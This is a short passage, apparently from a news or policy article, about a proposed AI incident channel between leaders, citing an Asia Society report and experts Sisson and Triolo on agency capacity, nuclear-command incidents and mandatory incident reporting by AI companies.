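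The channel would also need officials who know enough to use it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. But a private company may be the first to notice that its system has caused one, so Triolo says each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it.
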